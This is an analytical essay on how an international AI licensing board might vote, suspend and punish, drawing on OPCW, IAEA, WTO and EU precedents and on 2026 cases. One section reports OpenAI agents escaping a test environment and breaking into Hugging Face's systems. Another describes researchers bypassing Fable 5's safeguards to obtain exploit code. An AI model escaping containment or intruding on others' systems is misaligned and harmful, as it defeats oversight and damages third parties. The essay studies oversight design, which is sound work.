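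The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, adopting a decision that Qatar drafted and 66 other states co-sponsored. According to AP (2026), inspectors had by then found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule, and the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile at a site north of Damascus. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more. Syria has its vote back even though its declaration is still incomplete.

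An AI board would face the same difficulty whenever a licensee changed its management or its sponsor changed its government. A strict condition for lifting a suspension prevents the sponsor from negotiating around it, but it can also prolong the punishment of people who are now cooperating. If the treaty let a supermajority relax the condition, as the Conference did for Syria, the sponsor would have to win over most of the states that had condemned its licensee.

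### Two governments with a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would create an Executive Council that makes all its "proactive" decisions by consensus. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China. An expert staff under the council, called the Coalition Technical Body, would do the daily work of verification, but either government could veto its decisions. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

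A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which may order extra monitoring, require the accused to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council must first determine that there was a violation. If that determination counts as a proactive decision, as the draft seems to intend, neither the United States nor China can be found in breach without its own consent.

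Consensus would work better against developers in other countries, because those countries have no veto. The two governments could find such a developer in noncompliance whenever they agreed, though either could also protect an ally by withholding its agreement.

Under the draft, either country can block a training run between the two limits, whereas a disagreement about whether a licensee has cheated has no consequence for the licensee. Before such a run can begin, inspectors from both countries must be present at the data centre and approve it in writing. Either side may withhold approval or require changes, and the article does not oblige it to give a reason.

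| Decision | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Finding that either of them broke the agreement | No finding |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | No inspection |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | No run |
| Technical staff's order to pause a run | Either government can veto the order |
| Director-General's emergency change to a limit | The change lapses after 30 days |

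The last two rows cover training that is already under way. The technical staff can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, but the developer's sponsoring state could presumably veto the order. The Director-General can also change the computing limits at once when waiting would create a security risk, but the change needs the Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. If he lowered the limit on the first day of a seven-week run, he could delay the run for a month. The sponsoring state could then refuse its approval, and the run could resume.

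So each government has strong control over the other's training runs before they begin, but little afterwards. In the hypothetical case, this would help only if the licensee had asked for permission. If it trained in secret, the rival's inspectors would have had no chance to refuse permission, and any finding would need the sponsoring state's vote. The draft makes a breach easier to prove, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. The accuser needs to show only that the run took place and was too large, but the sponsoring state can still block the finding.

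Requiring both governments' approval makes sense in a treaty meant to halt AI development. If the United States and China refuse each other's runs out of spite, fewer models get trained, which is roughly the draft's aim. But a licensing regime is supposed to let its licensees work, and a rival that could refuse their runs without explanation could do them serious commercial harm. The problem grows with every government that must agree. If each one independently and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless runs, two governments would stop about 10% of them and fifteen would stop 54%.

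A very high bar for findings could also make states more likely to act alone. Article XII of the draft lets any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions are supposed to be a last resort, but they require no prior finding of a violation, and the Executive Council reviews them afterwards. If that review also needs consensus, the United States or China could block condemnation of its own attack. The commentary expresses the hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act, but a state has little reason to wait if it knows the accused can block the ruling.

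### Reversed votes

In an ordinary vote, a proposal fails unless enough members support it. In a reversed vote, it takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. Diplomats sometimes call these green-light and red-light procedures. The number of votes required is a poor guide to how hard it is to act unless the default is also known, because the same number can protect the accused in an ordinary vote and the accuser in a reversed one.

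Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in that decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, instead requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an on-site inspection.

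| Agreement | Council | The inspection goes ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 states | Fewer than 31 members vote against it |
| Test-ban treaty | 51 states | At least 30 members vote for it |
| MIRI's draft | United States and China | Both agree |

Suppose that 45% of a council's members favour an inspection, 25% oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical inspection would go ahead, because only about ten members would vote against it and blocking it takes 31. The nuclear inspection would fail, with only 23 of the 30 votes it needs. MIRI's commentary says its challenge inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but MIRI has reversed the vote. If the United States were the accuser and the suspected site were in China, China could refuse.

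The test-ban treaty changes the voting default during an inspection. Once the inspectors have sent in a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members vote to stop it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a further vote in favour. An AI treaty could likewise require a vote to enter a data centre, no further vote to stay, and a separate vote before inspectors examine the licensee's code.

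These rules govern inspections, and a mistaken finding of noncompliance does more damage than an unnecessary inspection, which takes some of the licensee's time and may expose a few trade secrets. Also, as far as is publicly known, states have never used the chemical procedure, so nobody can say how well it would work against a determined government. Making it easy to proceed does not help if no state is willing to make the accusation.

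Even so, a treaty could reverse the vote on findings, so that the secretariat's finding of noncompliance would stand unless the board rejected it. The table below uses the same fifteen states, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others.

| Votes needed to reject | Mistaken finding stands | Mistaken finding stands, if four hostile states never reject it | Correct finding falls, if the sponsor and three allies always reject it |
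|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 68% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 96.5% | 100% | Practically never |

Reversing the vote moves the advantage of a supermajority from the sponsoring state's friends to its enemies. If rejection takes ten votes, the sponsor needs six votes besides its own bloc's four to save a guilty licensee, and it will hardly ever get them. But if four hostile states refused to reject anything, an innocent licensee would need ten of the remaining eleven votes, and would get them only about a third of the time.

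The table assumes that the staff have already made a finding, so the overall chance of a false finding depends heavily on how often they wrongly accuse compliant licensees. If they wrongly accuse one in twenty, and rejection takes ten votes, that chance is 0.3%, or 3.4% with the hostile bloc. If they wrongly accuse one in four, it is 1.5%, or 17% with the bloc. A reversed vote in effect lets the secretariat decide and the board correct serious mistakes. Requiring unanimity to reject would make the board's power to correct almost useless, since a single state could preserve any finding.

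Reversed votes suit governments that want a finding to stand but do not want to be seen supporting it. A small country that depends on American chips might never vote to condemn an American developer. Under a reversed rule, it can let the finding stand by abstaining and truthfully tell Washington that it took no part. Reversed votes make findings easier to reach but weaken the claim that the board has committed itself to enforcing them. A finding can stand without any government having voted for it, so there may be no minister's vote to point to when a chip shipment has to be stopped.

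That drawback matters less for an interim suspension, which needs enforcement for only a few weeks and does not declare anyone guilty. If the treaty kept the suspension in force until ten board members voted to lift it, the sponsoring state would no longer gain from delay. An innocent licensee would still have a 94% chance of release on the figures above, or 32% if four hostile states always refused. A fixed expiry date would protect the licensee from a hostile bloc that wanted to keep its data centre shut.

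### A rule that other votes can starve

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone furthest with reversed votes. Under the trade agreement that came before it, a panel of experts could rule that a country had broken the rules, but members adopted the ruling by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, which took effect in 1995, members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree. The same default applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions against a country that ignores the ruling.

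In practice the experts decide and the members' approval is a formality. Large countries could no longer veto rulings against them, which gave small countries a way to win. The UN used a related default in the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran.

The United States then found another decision it could veto. A losing country can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose members are appointed by consensus, and the United States refused to agree to new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal. The reversed vote is still in the rules, but WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can now block a ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

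The founders of an AI board would therefore have to find every ordinary vote that the reversed vote depends on. If the secretariat's finding stands unless the board rejects it, a great power will try to block the appointment of the people who make findings, or the budget that pays for them. A treaty could give those decisions safe defaults too. Officials could stay in office until the board chose their successors, and last year's budget could continue until members agreed on a new one. Any appeal could lapse after a fixed time if nobody was available to hear it.

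### Spain and Portugal

The European Union uses reversed votes against its own members. Countries in the euro area are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. The EU adopted Regulation 1173/2011 during the debt crisis to help enforce this limit. Once finance ministers decide that a government with an excessive deficit has failed to take effective action, the European Commission must recommend a fine within 20 days. The fine takes effect unless ministers reject it within ten days by a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their populations. Only the votes of the other euro countries count.

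The rule seemed to solve a familiar problem. Finance ministers who expected to miss their own targets one day were reluctant to punish a colleague, and under an ordinary vote they could spare him by failing to agree. With the vote reversed, they would need a large majority to protect him.

The first serious test came in 2016. Portugal had missed its deadline for bringing its deficit below 3%, and Spain was not on course to meet its own. On 12 July the ministers decided that neither had taken effective action, which started the procedure for a fine. The standard fine was 0.2% of national income, about €2 billion for Spain. But the regulation let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a government made a reasoned request or economic circumstances were exceptional. Both governments made such a request, and on 27 July the Commission proposed a fine of zero, citing the difficult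 economic environment, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply in future. The ministers accepted this in August.

The reversed vote did not help produce a penalty here, because it could only protect what the Commission proposed, which was a fine of zero. The rule had made it hard for ministers to block a fine on Spain and Portugal, so the decision moved to the Commission, which now had to take the blame for any fine. In an AI regime, a sponsoring state that could not get ten votes on the board would likewise turn to the secretariat. The staff would know that whatever they proposed would almost certainly stand, which would give some officials a reason to propose very little.

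The Commission was firmer in a narrower case. In 2015 it recommended fining Spain about €19 million for misreporting the Valencia region's finances, and the ministers imposed the fine by an ordinary vote, under another article of the same regulation. Perhaps this was because the sum was small and the charge concerned false figures rather than a government's whole economic policy. The case suggests that a clear breach and a modest penalty may matter more than whether the vote is reversed.

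An AI treaty could limit the secretariat's discretion by fixing a minimum penalty for each breach, though this would also prevent sensible exceptions. It could also let others bring a finding if the staff would not, just as any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection. Those findings should need an ordinary vote to pass, because a reversed vote would let any rival condemn a licensee unless ten governments voted against the finding. The treaty would probably also need to cap accusations, much as MIRI's draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Without a cap, a licensee could spend the whole year answering accusations from its sponsor's rivals.

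## How fast each procedure can decide

Before a licensing body can find a licensee in noncompliance, somebody has to establish the facts, and governments will usually negotiate over them. A better voting rule doesn't speed up either step. The IAEA has taken Iran through the whole process twice, and the vote wasn't what made it slow either time.

### Iran's two cases

One case began in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites. The other began with uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the Agency has been asking Iran to explain since 2019.

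| | Case that began in 2002 | Case that began in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of noncompliance | September 2005 | 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions |
| Report to the Security Council | 2006 | 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions |

The European talks with Iran account for part of the three years before the 2005 finding. Fact-finding took most of the six years before the later finding, because inspectors needed answers that Iran would not give.

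The Board then waited another 454 days to report Iran to the Council. It had been considering the step since June 2025, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The intervening months included both diplomacy and war. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a finding of noncompliance to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. If that was a separate finding, the Board reported it to the Council about three months later.

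The voting rule caused almost none of this delay. The Board needs only a simple majority, so the 19 members who found Iran in noncompliance could have reported it the same day. Once a majority was ready, the Board voted eight days after the staff's report of 1 September. A stricter rule might have blocked a report altogether. If the Board needed two thirds of all its members, as the OPCW's Executive Council does, a report would take 24 votes, and the members accusing Iran were still one vote short in 2026.

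Since the bombing, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, so the Board knew less about the stockpile when it reported Iran than when it found Iran in noncompliance. Server logs are much easier to delete than uranium is to hide, so an AI board that waited for a reluctant developer to cooperate could also lose evidence.

### The pace of AI

In June 2026 Anthropic stated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(d/122) in d days, or about 13-fold in 454 days. If the trend lasted for three years, the time from the 2002 disclosure to the 2005 finding, task length would grow about 500-fold.

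Growth in the length of tasks models can handle matters here because tests and safeguards designed for the model in the original complaint may be out of date when the board votes. Task length does not measure danger, since a model that can handle longer bookkeeping jobs is not necessarily more dangerous, and a short answer about a pathogen could do great harm.

The length of a training run is a more direct measure. In the hypothetical case, the unusual power use lasted 49 days, so a procedure that takes longer cannot stop such a run even if inspectors notice it on the first day, and they may notice it much later. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that checking declarations more often raises costs roughly in proportion. Inspectors who read the power records weekly instead of quarterly could catch the run with about six weeks left, at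 roughly 13 times the cost. Baker and colleagues add that saving a few hours on detection is worth little if requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

### Six weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public the next day.

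An outside account of what the agents had done took longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the inquiry and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company says the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident, so the inquiry did not cover the period when it developed. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

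METR wants future inquiries to trace such behaviour to the training that reinforced it and to check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

It took about a week to learn whose agents were responsible and about six weeks to get an independent account of their behaviour, and explaining the cause properly could take months. The developer in this case cooperated. An inspectorate with a right of entry could start sooner than METR did, but it would often face a developer that wanted the inspection to fail.

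A treaty could save time by making the break-in itself a breach, whatever caused it. The secretariat could then make a finding as soon as it knew who was responsible, and investigate the cause while deciding on a remedy. This would not work for some rules, such as a ban on deliberate concealment, because somebody has to establish what the developer knew, which is part of the slower stage of the inquiry.

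### The order to Anthropic

The United States acted much faster against Anthropic in June 2026, after far less inquiry. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The letter led to an 18-day shutdown of both models.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that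 the government had provided only verbal evidence.

The government's account was different. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

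Anthropic had little opportunity for review afterwards, because *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a legal power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

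Negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so some disruption to customers continued after the suspension ended.

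Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified, since both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government could probably have learned this by testing for a few days before the shutdown. But a bypass as serious as Sacks described could have done a lot of damage in those few days.

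### Which procedures could stop a seven-week run

| Who decided | Case | Time taken | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabinet secretary | US order to Anthropic, from the models' release | 3 days | Little formal process |
| A secretariat | Euratom and ANF, from the company's report to the finding | 77 days | Hearing and written decision |
| A secretariat | Euratom and Dounreay, from stock-take to warning | About a year | Dispute over the accounts |
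| A board | IAEA and Iran, from the staff's last report to the vote | 8 days | Preparing a resolution |
| A board | IAEA and Iran, from the 2025 finding to the report to the Council | 454 days | Diplomacy and war |
| A two-thirds vote | OPCW and Syria, from the investigators' report to the loss of voting rights | 378 days | Time to comply, then a wait for the Conference |

Only the order to Anthropic and the Board's eight-day vote took less than seven weeks, and the vote came after years of investigation. A hardware trigger could stop a run immediately, but someone would still have to check whether the alarm was real. Unless the licensee admits the breach, a procedure with a proper inquiry is unlikely to produce a finding before a seven-week run ends.

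The wait for a meeting is the easiest delay to remove. If a board's five regular meetings a year were evenly spaced, they would be 73 days apart, and a 49-day run starting at a random time would have about a one-in-three chance of falling entirely between two of them. Emergency meetings or votes by secure video link would remove this wait. They would not help the members agree, and under a supermajority rule the accusers must persuade more governments.

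### Interim suspension

A regime can afford a slow finding if it can order a quick halt. Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the developer for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, activity or staff more intensively than routine checks allow.
3. Use more intrusive methods, which might end with inspectors reading the developer's code.
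4. In extreme cases, demand that the developer turn off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that developers cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

The order makes sense if the aim is to intrude as little as possible, but it is risky when time is short. Suppose inspectors notice the suspicious run on its first day, and each of the first three responses takes two weeks. The pause would come on day 42, with 86% of the run complete. If each took three days, it would come on day 9, with 18% complete. When a run could finish before the inquiry does, the pause should probably come first, with questioning during it.

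In the hypothetical case, the inspectors saw the power records only after seven weeks, so turning off the chips would no longer prevent anything. An interim order would have to cover the model instead. It could prohibit the licensee from releasing the suspected model, training it further or using it in research, and require the licensee to preserve every log. Inspectors would struggle to verify that nobody was using a copy elsewhere. Baker and colleagues note that pauses have a similar limit, because they provide assurance only about the clusters a developer has declared.

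The head of the secretariat could order the halt without calling a meeting, but the American case shows the danger of giving one official this power without requiring written reasons. An AI treaty could require the order to name the suspected breach and summarise the evidence, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could also require a judge to confirm or cancel the order within three days, as the president of the EU's Court of Justice does when a company refuses a nuclear inspection. The judge would have to decide only whether the suspicion was reasonable and a halt was urgent, not whether there was a breach.

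*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, proposes similar limits in American law. Under its proposal, the executive could restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. A board of states could take Congress's role in an international regime.

The order also needs an end date. Fourteen days seems a reasonable starting point, because it took about a week to identify the culprit in the Hugging Face case and 18 days to settle the dispute over Fable 5. The board could vote for a longer suspension if the evidence had grown stronger. A fixed end date gives a guilty licensee a reason to stall, so any time the licensee spends withholding records that the inspectors have asked for should not count toward the limit.

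The suspension should end early if the licensee answers the question that caused it. In the hypothetical case, the licensee would do this by showing that the chips had been serving customers. Without this condition, whoever imposed the suspension can ask for other things in exchange for lifting it. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it also promised the government early access to future models and computing power for government research. Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and they may well be useful, but a developer whose main products are offline would find it hard to refuse such requests.

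### Paying for a mistaken halt

An innocent licensee should get compensation, and the direct cost is fairly easy to estimate. Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. At that price, wrongly idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over 14 days. If the regime made one such mistake a year, ten licensees could cover it by each paying about $6.7 million a year into a common fund.

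Compensation for suspended runs should not come from the secretariat's operating budget. If suspending a suspicious run could leave an official unable to pay her inspectors the next year, she would have a strong reason to let it continue. A licensee whose poor records caused the suspicion should get less compensation or none, which would also encourage other licensees to keep good records.

This estimate leaves out lost sales and lost progress, which could be much larger. They are also harder to prove, since a developer can always claim it was about to overtake its rivals. The treaty could set a fixed daily rate to avoid years of argument over the amount, though a developer suspended just before a major release would feel cheated.

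### Is a halt already a punishment?

A licensee could object that an interim suspension would still have lasting effects, because rivals would keep working during the halt and the licensee couldn't get the time back. Suppose a licensee is 30 days ahead of its nearest competitor. A 14-day suspension would cut the lead to 16 days, and a suspension as long as the Hugging Face inquiry would put the competitor ahead before anyone had found the licensee in breach.

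The loss depends on how close the developer's rivals are. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days and 11% in 18. A delay that long may not matter much to a developer with a comfortable lead, but it could decide which of two close rivals wins a large contract. Three 14-day suspensions in a year would total 42 days, so a hostile state that could keep raising new suspicions might do real damage without winning a vote on a finding.

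Still, the objection considers only the harm from halting an innocent developer. If p is the probability that the run is a breach, C is the harm from a mistaken halt and H is the harm from letting a prohibited run finish, a halt is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is ten times C, a halt is worthwhile when p is above about 9%. If competition makes a mistaken halt five times as harmful, H is only twice C and the threshold rises to about 33%. A close race is a reason to demand better evidence before a suspension. It would rule out suspensions only if a prohibited run would do little harm, in which case the treaty would have little reason to prohibit it.

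The treaty can also make the halt less disruptive. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can resume from the last copy with little repeated work. The order could cover only the suspicious cluster and leave the licensee's other products running. Lutnick's order was formally limited to foreign nationals but made both models unavailable to everyone. This suggests that officials should ask the developer what it would have to switch off to comply before they order a halt. The treaty could also prohibit a second suspension on the same evidence, which would make repeated accusations less useful to a rival.

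The effect of a threatened suspension on other developers is harder to limit. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had ways to restrict models they did not share with the government before release, even though the president's executive order had made such sharing voluntary. An international official with the power to suspend licences could put the same pressure on licensees over matters outside their licences. If she had to publish every formal order and every request to delay or restrict a model, other governments could at least see when she had done so.

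## Whether like cases are treated alike

Publishing every order would also let governments compare one case with another. The IAEA's record is the most useful one for such a comparison. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports that by 2015 the agency had dealt with more noncompliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Its staff had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements, and the Board had found six of them in noncompliance.

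| State | Finding | Breach | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret nuclear weapons programme | UN Security Council, after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Undeclared separation of 100 milligrams of plutonium | Romania's new government |
| North Korea | 1993 | Undeclared plutonium, and no access to suspected waste sites | IAEA inspectors, later helped by American satellite images |
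| Libya | 2004 | Undeclared uranium enrichment programme | Libya, after talks with the United States and Britain |
| Iran | 2005 | Undeclared enrichment and other work | The United States in private, then an Iranian opposition group in public |
| Syria | 2011 | Undeclared construction of a reactor | The United States, after Israel bombed the site |
| South Korea | None (reported 2004) | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium separation | South Korea |
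| Egypt | None (reported 2005) | Undeclared nuclear material and facilities | IAEA staff, from scientific publications |

Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022) dates the first noncompliance finding against Iran to 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, rather than to the Board's 2005 resolution. The table leaves out the second finding, made in 2025.

The table seems to show favouritism, but the seriousness of the breaches could explain the result nearly as well. The Board spared South Korea, an American ally, and Egypt, a close American partner, while the United States was hostile to most of the states the Board condemned. If the Board had picked two of the eight states to spare at random, it would have had a 1 in 28 chance of picking this pair. But Findlay considers three of the eight cases less serious, and these are two of them. The third, Romania's, is the most useful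 comparison because the Board did make a finding there.

### Romania's 100 milligrams

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work, including an enrichment experiment that began in 1979 and the separation of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments. Romania's breach was a single episode in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The government that replaced him discovered it in 1992 and asked for an inspection.

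The chair of the Board said in November 2004 that South Korea's failure to report was of serious concern, but that the quantities were not significant and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. Both mitigating points also applied to Romania. But in 1992 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, had told the Board that small quantities did not excuse a state from scrupulously observing its agreement. South Korea was in noncompliance by Blix's standard, and Romania probably was not by the one the chair used in 2004.

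Carlson offers a principled reason for sparing South Korea and Egypt. He treats noncompliance as a material breach, one that violates something essential to the agreement's purpose and is serious enough for the Security Council. If a state fails to declare material, he argues, the IAEA should presume that the state may have been diverting it to weapons unless the state shows otherwise. Such a failure can also result from poor training, weak oversight or misunderstanding, and he finds these problems in both countries. By his test, it may have been wrong to condemn Romania, since 100 milligrams of plutonium is far too little for a weapon.

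The test fits South Korea less well than it fits Egypt. Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, thought the Board had underestimated the case. South Korea would not acknowledge its plutonium experiments in 1999, and it refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Such conduct ought to count somewhat against a state that has to rebut a suspicion.

Some other reasons had nothing to do with the breach. According to Findlay, American officials who dealt with Korea did not want an important ally treated like Iran, and South Korea lobbied hard in Washington. The US ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, suggested reporting it anyway, but some people suspected that he mainly wanted to make it easier to report Iran. The Board then took the South Korean outcome into account when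 it considered Egypt, so leniency toward South Korea helped to justify leniency toward Egypt. Egypt could also point out that its undeclared work was up to 40 years old and that its scientists had published some of it.

The size of the breach therefore explains why nobody wanted sanctions against South Korea or Egypt, but not why Romania received a finding and they did not. Perhaps the Board's standards had changed in twelve years, though it never announced a change. More likely, Romania received a finding because its new leaders did not mind one. ElBaradei later wrote that they had asked for the inspection to discredit Ceaușescu further. An AI licensee's new managers might likewise welcome a finding against the people they had replaced, while managers still in charge would fight one.

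The United States had only one of the 35 votes on the IAEA Board when South Korea avoided a finding of noncompliance. An AI board that gave every state one vote could still be lenient toward a great power's allies.

The outcome did not depend on how sure the Board was of the facts either. South Korea admitted its experiments, while Syria denied building a reactor, and the IAEA's staff concluded only that the building Israel had bombed was "very likely" one. The Board found Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and South Korea voted in favour. An undeclared reactor is much graver than a laboratory experiment, so the Board had a good reason to treat the two differently. But Syria's ally Russia voted against the finding, arguing that a destroyed site could not threaten anyone. Findlay sees the shrinking majorities, from 22 votes against Iran in 2005 to 17 against Syria,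 as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. The majorities have since grown, to 19 and then 23 in recent votes on Iran.

### Failures, breaches and noncompliance

Because noncompliance has no agreed definition, the Board can treat similar cases differently without contradicting itself. The staff publish a glossary, but its 2022 edition defines noncompliance only as a violation of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, and Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the glossary has no legal force. The vagueness can hurt an accused state as well as help it. Alvira adds that it lets people mistake a finding of noncompliance for proof of a secret weapons programme. Israel attacked Iran a day after the June 2025 finding and reportedly used it to justify war.

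Since 2003, the staff have let the Board decide whether to use the word "noncompliance". Findlay compared the staff's reports and found that their wording was a poor predictor of what the Board did next.

| Report | How the staff described the conduct | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, June 1992 | "Non-compliance" | Recorded noncompliance by the former regime |
| Iran, June 2003 | "Failures", "a matter of concern" | Made no finding |
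| Iran, November 2003 | "Breaches", "serious concerns" | Made no finding until 2005 |
| Libya, February 2004 | "In breach of its obligation to comply" | Found noncompliance |
| South Korea, November 2004 | "Failures", "a matter of serious concern" | Made no finding |
| Egypt, February 2005 | "Repeated failures", "a matter of concern" | Made no finding |
| Syria, May 2011 | "Very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared | Found noncompliance |

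The IAEA's lawyers advised ElBaradei in 2003 that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same thing, but governments still fought over which to use in the report on Iran. The United States wanted "non-compliance", while other members pressed the staff to leave it out, according to Olli Heinonen, then a senior inspector. Governments had not fought over the word in the cases of Iraq, Romania and North Korea, where the Board broadly agreed that a breach had occurred and that the Security Council should be told.

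Australia argued at the time that avoiding the word let politics into what should have been a technical recommendation. Findlay sees a case for the opposite view, that the staff kept out of politics by describing the facts and leaving the label to governments. But the practice means that readers cannot tell from the staff's report whether the staff think one state's conduct is as bad as another's.

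Findlay doubts that defining noncompliance would help much, since people would still argue about how to apply the definition to marginal cases. Carlson is more worried about inconsistency and wants the IAEA and its members to agree on what the term means. Blix told an interviewer that one flat tyre on a car belonging to the inspectors' Iraqi escorts was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. Asked where he would draw the line, he answered, "Somewhere between one and two." He had a good reason to keep the line vague, since a precise answer would have told Iraq how much it could obstruct inspectors without consequences.

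A licensee may also treat a numerical threshold as an allowance for cheating. The inspectors count a gap in a state's nuclear accounts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 100 grams. The first gap they found in North Korea's accounts was 60 grams, and the staff debated whether to tell Blix at all. They told him because they suspected that there was more. An AI treaty could define any undeclared run above a certain size as a breach, so that the licensee knows what it must never do, without promising to ignore smaller runs.

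### Iran's complaints

Iran says the IAEA is biased against it. In 2012 its ambassador told the Board that the Agency was exceeding its mandate by pursuing bogus "intelligence information", according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). After the 2025 bombing, Iran accused the Director General of partiality and the Agency of double standards. Alvira answers that Iran conflates the staff's technical work with the Board's political decisions and should resolve the questions that led to the finding.

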